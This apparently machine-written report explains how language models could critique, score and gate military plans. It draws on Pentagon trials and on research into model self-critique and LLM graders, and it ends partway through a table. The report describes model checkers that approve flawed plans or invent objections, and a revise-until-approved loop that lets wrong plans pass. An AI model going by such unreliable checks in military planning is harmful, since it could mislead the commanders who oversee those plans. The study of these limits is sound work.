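# Language Models as Critics and Graders of Military Plans

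## Why militaries want models to review plans, and what a review must do

A military plan sets out how a force will carry out a mission: which units go where, in what order, with what support, and what they do when the enemy interferes. In a large headquarters, a staff of officers writes the plan for a commander, and other people check it before anyone acts on it. Armed forces, most openly the American ones, are now experimenting with using large language models (AI systems that take in and produce text) to write plans or parts of them. A few projects also use a model to check plans.

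### How a staff writes a plan, and who checks it

Planning starts with a mission from a higher headquarters. The staff works out what the mission requires, what forces and time it has, what it may not do, and what it is assuming. American doctrine calls this step mission analysis. The staff then develops several courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission, each detailed enough for the commander to compare with the others. To resupply a garrison on an island, one course of action might send ships through the nearest strait at night, and another might fly the cargo in over three days. Each must accomplish the mission, be feasible for the force, produce a result worth the resources and risk, differ meaningfully from the alternatives, and be complete. The staff plays each one through, compares them against criteria the commander has approved, and recommends one. The commander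 picks one, combines two, or sends the staff back to work. The staff then turns the decision into a detailed plan or an order with tasks for each unit.

All of this takes a lot of labour. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, called joint planning "complex, time-consuming, and resource-intensive" in a solicitation quoted in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, say that an operational plan takes two years to write and is often obsolete by the time it is printed. They write for Scale AI, which sells planning software, so the criticism also serves the company's commercial interests.

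The earliest check is the staff's own wargame. One officer, usually from the intelligence section, plays the enemy, and the group works through a course of action in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. This catches flaws in how the parts fit together, such as a tanker aircraft that leaves before the fighters need it, or a bridge that two units need at the same hour. Models can also take part, as they did in a November 2025 NATO experiment described in the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). The wargame's weakness is that the lead planner is responsible for it, and the people testing the plan are largely the people who wrote it.

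One remedy for that is a red team, a group of people, ideally from outside the planning group, assigned to challenge the plan's assumptions and argue the adversary's side. If the planners assume that a neighbouring country will open its airspace, the red team asks what happens if it refuses. The red team is responsible for the quality of its challenge, and the commander can overrule it.

Military lawyers check the plan, especially its targets, against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. They catch actions that would work but are forbidden. They are accountable for their advice, but the decision remains the commander's responsibility.

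Finally, the plan goes to a higher headquarters, which can see problems the planners cannot, such as two commands counting on the same tankers or an opening move that the political leadership would never agree to. For major American plans, the Joint Staff, the services and other commands all comment before the Secretary of Defense or a delegate gives approval. Whoever approves a plan takes on responsibility for it.

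The phrase "a model reviews the plan" could refer to any of these four quite different jobs. A model that is good at spotting the early tanker may be useless on the airspace question. Each job also includes being accountable for the result, which a model cannot do.

### Critic, grader, gate

In this report, the drafting model is the language model that writes the plan or course of action, and the checking model is the one that reviews it. They may be two different products, or the same model in a fresh session with different instructions. The checking model's output can take three forms, and an invented plan shows how much they differ.

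Suppose the drafting model proposes to resupply the island with two ships crossing the strait at night. A drone with an optical camera will watch for fast attack boats, and fighters will stand by at a mainland base. The forecast is for low cloud.

A checking model used as a critic lists the plan's flaws in words. Here it might return three: the camera cannot see through the forecast cloud, so the ships cross blind; the fighters need 25 minutes to arrive, but the attack boats need ten; and the plan names no second port if the first is damaged. A planner can check each one within minutes against the weather report, the map or the timetable.

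When the same model is used as a grader, it returns a score or a ranking, an arrangement research papers call "LLM-as-a-judge". It works from a rubric, the written criteria for scoring, and might give a plan 4 out of 5 for accomplishing the mission, 2 for feasibility, 3 for acceptable risk and 3 for completeness, for a total of 12 out of 20. Totals like this make it possible to rank three hundred plans. But a total is much harder to check than the remark about the camera, because a plan with a good camera and an illegal target could also score 12.

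A gate is a review whose output is pass or fail, and a plan that fails goes no further without rework. If the rule is that no criterion may fall below 3, the convoy plan fails on feasibility and goes back to the drafting model, perhaps before any human has seen it. A gate is often just a grader with a threshold, which some person has to choose. When a critic raises a bogus objection, a planner loses a few minutes, but when a gate does so, planners may never see a sound plan. If a gate overlooks a real flaw, the plan moves on marked as passed. The false alarm rate is the share of sound plans that the checking model wrongly faults, and the miss rate is the share of flawed plans, or of real flaws, that it lets through. Anyone who wants to use a model as a gate needs to know both rates for the kind of plan it will check.

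### More options than people can read

The case for having models do some of the reviewing rests largely on the volume of plans, and the most quoted figures come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams had about two weeks to build planning aids and test them with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Six companies and one in-house team took part in the second round, in Las Vegas in July. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), the Air Force's own account, reports that two of the vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. A board that spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review those from one vendor.

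The "solutions", though, were all for one task, "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. It is one of 52 decisions into which the Air Force divides command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A solution might pair a bomb with an aircraft and add an intelligence plane and a data link. It is much smaller than a plan for resupplying an island, and it does not get its own formal review board. The Air Force also kept the companies anonymous and called their products "microservices", so it is unclear how many, if any, used language models.

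Henley reports that the accuracy of the 6,000 was on par with human performance. But Col. John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the experiment, told DefenseScoop that a single algorithm fix would have raised one vendor's share of viable and valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. He did not say whether this vendor was one of the two prolific ones. A batch of 6,000 would contain about 1,800 bad recommendations at 70 percent and still contain 600 at 90 percent. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said the machine's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, like failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. The camera in the invented convoy plan is a flaw of this kind. A reader has to know something about sensors to notice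 it, so a tired board on its two-hundredth option could easily miss it.

Even the speed figures are uncertain. Ohlund spoke of recommendations sixteen times faster. Claude said the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, from which Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference. Human reviewers would fall far behind at either ratio, but a planner deciding how much checking capacity to buy would get very different answers from the two.

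The third round, in September 2025, came closer to real planning. Teams had to generate courses of action with several possible paths, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's output was 97 percent viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent for the options that people produced in around 19 minutes. Human plans may need review more than the machine's do, but these figures do not establish that. They compare the best machine with human performance in general, and Henley does not say who judged viability or by what criteria. Claude's example of a subtle error in the second round had been about weather, yet the simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers fed in closed airfields and delays by hand. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions",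 a good starting point for a human to build on.

In the second round, the tools ranked their own recommendations by how well they fitted the commander's intent, and battle managers chose from the ranked list. With 300 candidates per problem, nobody reads the whole list, so the software was already doing part of a grader's work before anyone had decided to add a grader. The number of recommendations is likely to grow, since the Air Force has since combined tools from the first three rounds in a single event, described in U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

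### What exists in public view

Thunderforge is the project that comes closest to a model reviewer of war plans. The Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025, with Scale AI leading, Microsoft supplying language models, and Anduril, a weapons and software company, supplying its Lattice platform. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to be the first users. According to DefenseScoop, the military wanted the same software to draft plans and orders and to check courses of action by wargaming them automatically and comparing their advantages, disadvantages and risks.

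beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes how the programme checks plans. Several "agents" (models that carry out a task in steps, using tools and data) act as critics. Each reviews a war plan from the standpoint of a different military domain and flags weaknesses that human planners neglected. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. This was probably the second half of its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, for which a command official had promised AI-aided assessment of courses of action in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Neither article reports how many weaknesses the agents found, how many of those were real, or what they overlooked. Bryce Goodman, who led the programme, acknowledged that a model can present a convincing plan that,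 on closer inspection, sends a warship through Australia.

By January 2026 the reviewing function was still partly a promise. Tadross and Jonker wrote that Thunderforge agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test assumptions and validate courses of action. In the autumn a digest item, *Media Monitor* (2026), relayed a Breaking Defense piece about a Scale AI eBook. It reports that independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on a defence news site, makes a different claim, applying the same percentage to "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis takes place before any course of action exists, so the test,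 if sound, measured help with drafting and doesn't show whether a model can find flaws in a course of action.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In the release, the department promises rigorous testing but gives no results and does not mention reviewing plans. The programme matters here mainly because it will add to what needs review. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the programme conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

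In a more modest trial in November 2025, US Space Command brought more than 70 leaders together for four days to work on its 2026 campaign order. Four teams used three AI tools, and each team switched tools on the second day to compare the results. Staff members then verified the tools' output, a procedure that one of the organisers called "AI generated, human curated", according to *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026). Thunderforge proposes the reverse, with AI checking people's work. Space Command says the event streamlined planning across the whole command, but it gives no measurement of time saved or errors caught.

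None of these accounts describes a model that has replaced a human review board, or one whose approval a plan needs before it can proceed. Classified projects may have gone further. The public evidence consists of one trial of model critics with no published results, Air Force figures on generating options, and a figure for the speed of a step that comes before the review.

Better measurements are hard to get because a plan has no answer key. Several different plans for the same mission can all be sound. Most plans are never carried out, and when one is, the enemy and luck also affect the outcome, so a poor plan may succeed and a good one may fail. Testers therefore have to rely on expert judgement, as someone must have done for the 97 and 48 percent figures in the Air Force's third round, or plant flaws in a plan and count how many the model finds.

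## How a model critiques a plan

Critique is the easiest form of model review to try first, because a planner can check each objection before acting on it. No armed force appears to have published a procedure for critiquing plans with a model. Human red teams have techniques that can be applied to models, and experiments on puzzles, computer code and scientific papers give some idea of what improves a model's critiques.

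### An evacuation plan with four flaws

Suppose a drafting model has written a plan to evacuate 600 civilians from a town during a six-hour ceasefire. Four buses with 50 seats each will shuttle between the town's school and a reception camp, a round trip of three hours. The plan has annexes, which are attachments that each cover one function in detail. In the movement annex, the buses take the river road, but in the security annex, the escorts are on the hill road. The timetable depends on all 600 people being at the school when the first buses arrive, which nobody has confirmed. According to the intelligence annex, the militia outside the town will leave the convoy alone because it let two aid convoys through last month.

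Arithmetic is enough to show that the plan fails. Four buses carry 200 people at a time, so the evacuation takes three runs. The first load reaches the camp after 1.5 hours and the second after 4.5. The buses return to the school for the last 200 people after six hours, just as the ceasefire ends, and that load arrives after 7.5 hours. These times don't include boarding. With six buses, two runs would be enough, and the last load would arrive after 4.5 hours.

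The figure of 7.5 hours does not appear in the plan. The number of buses, the length of the trip and the ceasefire are in separate paragraphs, and each looks reasonable on its own.

### What the critic reads

The critic needs the whole plan, including its annexes, because nobody can find a conflict over roads between two annexes by reading only one. It also needs the order from the higher headquarters. If that order gives hospital patients priority, a plan that loads whoever is closest to the bus is wrong, even if its timetable works. Finally, it needs the facts behind the plan, such as seat counts, distances and the terms of the ceasefire. Without them, a critic can only check whether the plan is consistent with itself, and would miss the error if the drafting model had invented 150-seat buses and used that figure throughout.

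Evidence from software supports giving the critic plenty of context. In OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that a GPT-5 model reviewing proposed code changes caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole codebase and run the code. The parallel with a plan's annexes seems fair, because a change of route, like a change to one file, often looks harmless until someone checks what depends on it.

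Language models have trouble with maps. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to draft courses of action for a battalion. Their main problem was poor integration of graphics, though they also found misread data and inconsistent outputs. If a route appears only as a line on a map overlay, a model that reads only text can't find a conflict involving that route, so planners should write routes out as place names or coordinates.

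It is harder to decide whether the critic should see the drafting model's reasoning. Drafting notes can reveal an assumption that the finished plan doesn't state, such as "boarding time ignored". But they also contain the argument for the plan, and a critic that follows it may well make the same mistake. No public test on military plans appears to settle this. A simple compromise is to run the critic without the notes, save its objections, and then run it again with them.

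### One critic or several

The simplest arrangement is one critic that reads everything and returns one list. It costs little to run and reads both annexes together. The alternative is a critic for each function, which is roughly how the Thunderforge agents work. For the evacuation, a logistics critic would get the vehicle tables, a legal critic the ceasefire agreement and the rules of engagement, and an intelligence critic the reporting on the militia. A fourth would play the militia's commander. Each critic can then use detailed instructions and reference documents that would be too much for a general critic, and long comments on transport don't crowd out the legal points.

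Critics that each review one function can miss conflicts between annexes. In the road problem, the logistics annex uses the river road while the security annex puts escorts on the hill road, and each critic finds nothing wrong with its own annex. A review divided by function should therefore include another critic that lists every time, place and unit appearing in more than one annex and reports where the entries differ.

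Having critics work separately and a person merge their lists is cheaper than having the critics debate one another, and it is the sensible default. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debated school maths problems for two rounds, giving nine responses in all. The group got 83.0 percent right, while a majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2 percent. This evidence is limited because the model is old and each problem had one right answer. Even when they work separately, critics built on the same model may overlook the same things.

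### Red-team techniques as prompts

"Find the flaws in this plan" is a weak instruction because it lets the critic return whatever is easiest to write. Human red teams use set techniques, most of which are easy to turn into prompts.

An assumptions check might read: "List every statement that must be true for this plan to work and that nobody has confirmed. For each, give the paragraph, the consequence if it is false, and who could confirm it." The critic should then flag the 600 people at the school. This is probably the safest of the prompts, since the critic only has to read closely and identify what the documents do not establish.

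In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. A prompt for a model could be, "It is the next morning and some people are still in the town. Explain how this happened, using only details in the plan." Starting from the failure pushes the model to trace the bus runs, which it might never do in a general review. But the model may also invent a plausible cause with no basis in the documents, such as a flooded road or a drivers' strike, so the prompt should require it to cite a paragraph number for every cause.

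A prompt that asks for the adversary's best reply needs even tighter limits, for example: "You command the militia and have just watched the first convoy leave. Using only the forces listed in the intelligence annex, what do you do in the next two hours, and what in this plan would stop you?" A useful answer would be that the same four buses will come back along the same road three hours after they left, so the militia can set up a roadblock without scouting. Without the limit on forces, the critic may assume the militia has helicopters that the annex doesn't list.

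None of these prompts has a published detection rate on military plans. The best-tested instruction is a plainer one from research on self-critique, to go through a plan step by step and write down the state of things after each step.

### Objections a planner can settle

In an OpenAI experiment with models that criticised code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had each critique attach its comments to quoted passages of the answer under review. The same rule suits plans. It stops a critic from complaining that "logistics may prove challenging", and it lets a planner go straight to the sentence at fault. Each objection should also carry a severity and the evidence that would settle it. A good critique of the evacuation plan would look something like this:

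| Passage | Objection | Severity | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement annex, timetable | The third load arrives after 7.5 hours, but the ceasefire lasts six | Plan fails | A calculation from seats, trip time and number of people |
| Movement and security annexes | The buses take the river road and the escorts wait on the hill road | Plan fails if anyone attacks | A decision on one road for both |
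| Main plan, assumptions | Nobody has confirmed that 600 people can reach the school by the start | Serious | A call to the town council |
| Intelligence annex | Two aid convoys are thin evidence about buses that carry people out | Serious | Probably nothing before the operation, so prepare for a roadblock |

The fourth column shows how much a critic can catch. A critic with both annexes should usually find the contradiction between them, since this takes little more than reading. Scientific peer review has a similar problem, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI reviewers on it by inserting contradictions into manuscripts. An online search would not directly reveal these errors, so a reviewer has to find them in the text.

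Current models can easily divide 600 by 200 when checking the timetable, but the critic may never set up the calculation, or may set it up on one run and skip it on the next. A spreadsheet that takes the seats, trip time and window gives the same answer every time, so a calculation should settle any numerical question, even when the critic found the problem.

A critic can notice that the crowd at the school is an assumption, but it can't find out whether the assumption is true. Perhaps half the families live across a river with one ferry. The planner has to ask someone in the town who would know.

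The judgement about the militia is a harder problem because nobody can look up the answer. A critic can offer a rival reading of the same evidence. The aid convoys brought food into the area, while the buses take away people whose presence may protect the militia from shelling. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) argues that predictions built on past behaviour cannot anticipate when or how an adversary will act unconventionally, and gives Ukraine's fierce resistance in February 2022 as an example. It also draws on Clausewitz's point that each side's actions provoke reactions that neither can predict with certainty. The critic's reading is also a guess, no better founded than the original. The critic should use it to get the planner to prepare for a roadblock, without presenting it as a confident forecast.

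### Revision and when to stop

After the critique, a planner accepts or rejects each objection and gives a reason, and the drafting model revises the plan to address the accepted ones. The drafting model could sort the objections itself, which is faster, but then a bogus objection can damage a sound plan before anyone has checked it. The critic then reads the whole revised plan in a fresh session, because repairs can cause new faults. For example, adding two buses to the original four may fix the timetable but leave the fuel annex with enough diesel for only four.

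The best-documented revision loop for a military plan used feedback from humans rather than from a model. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory had GPT-4 models draft courses of action for a river crossing in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. They then gave two fixed rounds of comments. The first was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit", which is a good example of feedback because anyone can see whether the next draft follows it. After a human approved the plan, the system played it out several times in the game. This tested movement and firepower, but the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, which mostly held fixed positions and fired at whatever came into range, so a plan could easily pass even if it misjudged how a thinking enemy would react.

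A model told to find flaws can nearly always supply another one, so waiting for it to run out of objections means revising the plan's wording long after its substance is settled. It is better to stop when no accepted objection above a chosen severity remains open, with a cap of perhaps two or three rounds. Any issue still open at the cap, such as the militia, goes to the commander as a stated risk.

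Some of the critic's instructions belong in the prompt for the first draft. Huang and colleagues found that some reported gains from self-correction arose because the review prompt contained requirements missing from the first prompt. When they put the requirements into the first prompt for one writing task with set constraints, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. If the critic will be told to compare the last arrival with the end of the ceasefire, the drafting model should be told to do so too.

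### Can a model find its own mistakes?

A headquarters with only one approved model will want it to check its own drafts. The early evidence on this was discouraging. Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with no outside help. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. Researchers in earlier studies had found improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. Without it, the older GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong answers on the same problems.

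*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form a required stack. The puzzle is simple, but each action has preconditions, as in a real plan (the hand must be empty before it picks up a block), and a program named VAL can determine with certainty whether a plan works. GPT-4 wrote a plan, a separately prompted GPT-4 judged it, and the process repeated until the checker approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. Of 100 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 40 in a single attempt, 55 with its own critique, and 88 when VAL did the checking. The self-critique runs ended with 45 wrong plans, 38 of which the GPT-4 checker had approved.

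That is a miss rate of 84 percent, but it probably overstates how often the checker approved wrong plans. A loop that stops at approval sends the wrong plans it catches back for another try, so the wrong plans left at the end are mostly the ones the checker missed. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans and found that it approved 64 of 345 wrong ones, or 19 percent. Even that rate is dangerous in a loop. If the drafting model produced five wrong plans in a row and the checks were independent, the checker would approve at least one of them about 65 percent of the time. Anyone who has a plan revised until a model approves it should expect this effect and record the number of rounds.

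Stechly and colleagues also ran the full loop on 100 problems in each of four tasks. The table gives the percentage solved. The last column gives the results when an external program checked each answer and named the first error.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 24 with four numbers | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| Colour a graph so that neighbours differ | 16 | 2 | 37 |
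| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Blocksworld with disguised words | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Performance in graph colouring collapsed because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and the loop discarded good answers until it ran out of rounds. This was the opposite error from the false approvals in Blocksworld. The direction of the error depended on the task, so it is too simple to summarise this work as showing that models are too lenient on themselves.

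In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, the model solved 60 percent of problems when the external checker reported only that the plan was wrong, and 87 percent when it identified the first faulty step. These results don't really support their conclusion that the detail of the feedback mattered little. Valmeekam and colleagues had earlier found a smaller gap in the same direction, 74 against 86 percent. Of these tasks, Blocksworld is the most like a bus timetable, so it seems worth telling a model that is drafting a timetable which run is late.

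In the essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argued that models should propose plans and that an external verifier should criticise them and certify the final one. That is plainly right for Blocksworld. For the evacuation, a program could certify the timetable, but no program can certify what the militia will do.

Newer results give less reason for pessimism. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same Blocksworld problems. Self-critique raised the share solved from 49.8 to 85.5 percent. The share rose to 89.3 percent when the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict was used, with ties treated as "wrong". Feedback from a perfect checker gave 91.5 percent, so the model's own critique was nearly as effective on this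 task.

Much of the gain came from the critique prompt. For every action in the plan, the researchers instructed the model to look up the preconditions, verify that they held, and write out the state that resulted from applying the action. On 1,000 somewhat larger puzzles, this prompt raised the share solved from about 56 percent to 79.5 percent. When the researchers removed the definitions of the actions, the share fell to 74.4 percent, and when they also removed the three-step instruction, it fell to 64.0 percent. With only a general request to verify the plan by reasoning through it, the share was 57.5 percent, barely better than with no critique.

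For the evacuation, the equivalent instruction would be "After each bus run, write down the time, where the buses are, and how many people are still at the school." A critic that follows it will write "hour six, buses at the school, 200 people waiting", which makes the problem with the plan hard to miss. This may be the most useful prompt in the procedure, and it requires no military knowledge.

Self-critique has limits. False approvals remained the most common error in the DeepMind study, and on a harder set of delivery problems, with up to four cities and eight packages, self-critique raised the share solved only from 18.9 to 32.8 percent. An evacuation also has preconditions that no one has listed, unlike these puzzles, where every rule is written down.

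The models in that study dated from October 2024 and were not reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Tsui (2025) compared the two kinds in *Self-Correction Bench*. He placed the same wrong answers and wrong steps, mostly in maths, either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply, and kept everything else the same. His "self-correction blind spot" is the proportion by which the rate of successful correction falls when the error is in the model's own reply. Across 14 non-reasoning models it averaged 64.5 percent, so a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28 in its own.

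In reasoning models the blind spot was small, and sometimes negative. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which can run with reasoning on or off, reached the right answer in 88 percent of cases with it on and 33 percent with it off. Tsui traces the difference mainly to training data. Ordinary training examples contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while the examples for reasoning models contain many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot in the non-reasoning models by 89 percent.

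This supports pasting the plan into a fresh session as a document for review, rather than asking the drafting model to look over what it has just written, but the benefit may be modest. The 64.5 percent figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, and he warns that it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. When he took errors that models had made on their own and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, which he treats as a lower bound on the share they could have caught.

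OpenAI's code reviewer is probably the best public evidence on how reasoning models review their own kind of work at scale, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on model-written changes, against 53 percent for human-written ones. When the researchers cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its detection of known bugs fell faster on model-written code. Self-review therefore works well enough for daily use, though perhaps slightly less well than review of human work. Nobody has published the same comparison for plans, which are harder to check because a reviewer can't run them as it can run code.

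### Scoring a critic with planted flaws

Before relying on a critic, a staff can test it on a plan with known flaws. Experienced planners take a plan they consider sound, insert mistakes, and record where each one is. Suppose they plant eight flaws and the critic raises 12 objections, five of which each match a different planted flaw. Recall, the share of planted flaws found, is 5 out of 8, or 62.5 percent, which makes the miss rate 37.5 percent. Precision, the share of objections that are right, is at least 5 out of 12, or about 42 percent.

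Precision is "at least" 5 out of 12 because the other seven objections may include real flaws that were already in the plan, so someone has to check them. If three turn out to be real, precision rises to 8 out of 12, or 67 percent, while recall on the planted flaws does not change. For this reason, *To Err Is Human* (2025), which describes an AI checker for published research papers, measured the two separately. It measured precision by inspecting all 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers, and recall by injecting errors into several papers.

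Officers who have seen plans go wrong would write better planted flaws than a model would, though a staff in a hurry might ask a model to write them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on scientific papers, used errors written by a model, and a hand audit of a sample found that only 82.5 percent were valid. At that rate, one or two of eight planted flaws would not be flaws. The paper also warns that a model tends to plant the kind of error that other models notice, which would inflate the critic's score.

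*FLAWS* (2025) provides the closest published figure for how often models find hard, planted errors in long expert documents. It inserted errors that undermine a key claim into peer-reviewed papers, 713 cases in all. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified the error in only 39.1 percent of cases, even with ten guesses at the faulty passage. Newer models may well do better, and results on scientific papers may not carry over to operation orders. Still, a planner whose critic returns ten confident objections should not assume that the worst flaw is among them.

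A single recall figure can also mislead. If the five flaws found are all wrong sums and clashing annexes, and the three missed are all judgements about the enemy, then 62.5 percent hides the fact that the critic caught all of the first kind and none of the second. It makes sense to plant several flaws of each kind and report recall separately for each kind. The staff should also run the critic more than once, since its list may change, and run it on the unaltered plan to see how many flaws it reports there.

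### More flaws found, more flaws invented

A critic can catch more real flaws by raising more objections, but some of those objections will be wrong. McAleese and colleagues studied this tradeoff in 2024 with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Paid reviewers inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. To make the bugs harder to catch, the reviewers were supposed to check that a critic missed each one at least once in three tries. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers, who took a median of 50 minutes per example.

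Longer critiques covered more real problems but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicking. The researchers could adjust this balance with a search that generated many critiques and rewarded each additional highlighted passage by a chosen amount. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's list, and often deleted items from it, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. A planner who edits the critic's list before it reaches the drafting model does the same job as these reviewers.

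OpenAI's 2025 code reviewer is the nearest successor. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for deployment and that people bypass a noisy tool, so they chose to have the reviewer make fewer comments and accepted a modest loss of recall. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI, and within OpenAI authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. That figure, which comes from the company that sells the product, measures usefulness rather than precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

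Their rule for whether a comment is worth making carries over to plans. The expected value of a comment is

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose checking an objection takes ten minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching a timetable flaw now saves ten hours of rework. Then an objection to the timetable is worth raising if it has even a 5 percent chance of being right. A remark about clumsy wording that saves one minute is not worth raising even if it is certainly correct. If missing a flaw would leave 200 people in a town, the threshold drops further. So OpenAI's preference for a reviewer that comments sparingly probably shouldn't carry over fully to military plans. A critic could be instructed to raise even unlikely objections about anything that would make the plan fail, and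 not to comment on style.

A large number of drafts, however, is a reason to limit the objections to each one. A planner can work through twelve objections to one plan in an hour or two, but twelve for each of 300 options makes 3,600, which nobody will read.

### Trials with officers and staffs

The measured results on model critics come from outside the military. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) propose using AI-generated adversaries in officer training, but they do not report a trial. They argue that scripted exercises teach officers to recognise the exercise and that good human red teams need many experienced people. They also call for a doctrinal framework, trained instructors and continuing evaluation. Schroder and colleagues tested their system's drafting, not its critiques, on tactical scenarios that senior military professionals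 had written. The remaining military case is the Thunderforge exercise, whose results are not public.

A staff college could fill much of this gap in a few days by borrowing the CriticGPT design. It would give an exercise plan with planted flaws to officers working alone, to a model alone, and to other officers who start from the model's list. It would then count the planted flaws each group found, the false flaws it reported and the hours it took. The third group matters most because a headquarters would use a critic that way, and because those officers might search less carefully than officers working alone if the model reports no flaws.

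## How a model scores and ranks plans

A staff with 300 plans needs a grader to choose which one the commander should read first. A critic's objections help a planner repair a single plan but don't rank it against the others. Whoever sets up the grader must decide whether it scores plans one at a time or compares them in pairs, how closely it must follow the rubric, and how many times to run it. These decisions can change which plan ranks first even when the plans and the model stay the same. Most of the evidence comes from grading chatbot answers, and the closest military parallel is the umpiring of wargames.

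### Scores and ties

The simplest method is to score each plan on its own. Three hundred plans need 300 scores, and the staff can add a new plan later without regrading the rest. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established models as graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They warned that single scores may miss small differences between two good answers and may shift when the staff changes the grading model.

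The grading scale also affects how often a model's top scores tie. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models grade 15,406 chatbot answers, about four to each question, in five formats. With pass or fail, two or more answers tied for the top on 77 to 78 percent of questions, so the winner had to be chosen by chance. Top scores tied on 60 to 66 percent of questions with a scale of 1 to 5, and on 40 to 47 percent with a scale of 0 to 100.

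The 0 to 100 scale is much coarser than it looks. The models gave multiples of five between 75 and nearly 100 percent of the time, and Gondara and colleagues calculate that the scale effectively had only seven to ten values instead of 101. Plans that score 70 and 75 are therefore probably one step apart on a scale of about ten steps.

When the two better graders scored answers from 0 to 100, their top answer matched the top answer in a reference set about 61 percent of the time. The match rate was 57 or 58 percent on a scale of 1 to 5 and just over 50 percent for pass or fail, while a random pick would have matched 36 percent of the time. But the reference scores came from GPT-4, so these rates measure agreement with another model. The results are still a reason to have a gate return a number and let the staff apply the threshold, because the number preserves some order among the plans that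 pass.

### Criteria and their weights

A model can give a plan one overall score or a separate score for each criterion. An overall score depends on how the model weighs risk against speed, and nobody can tell whether that weighting was the same for every plan. Separate scores show where a plan lost points and let the commander set the weights.

Those weights can decide which plan ranks higher. Suppose a grader scores two evacuation plans, one with six buses on the hill road and one with boats on the river.

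| Criterion | Hill road | River |
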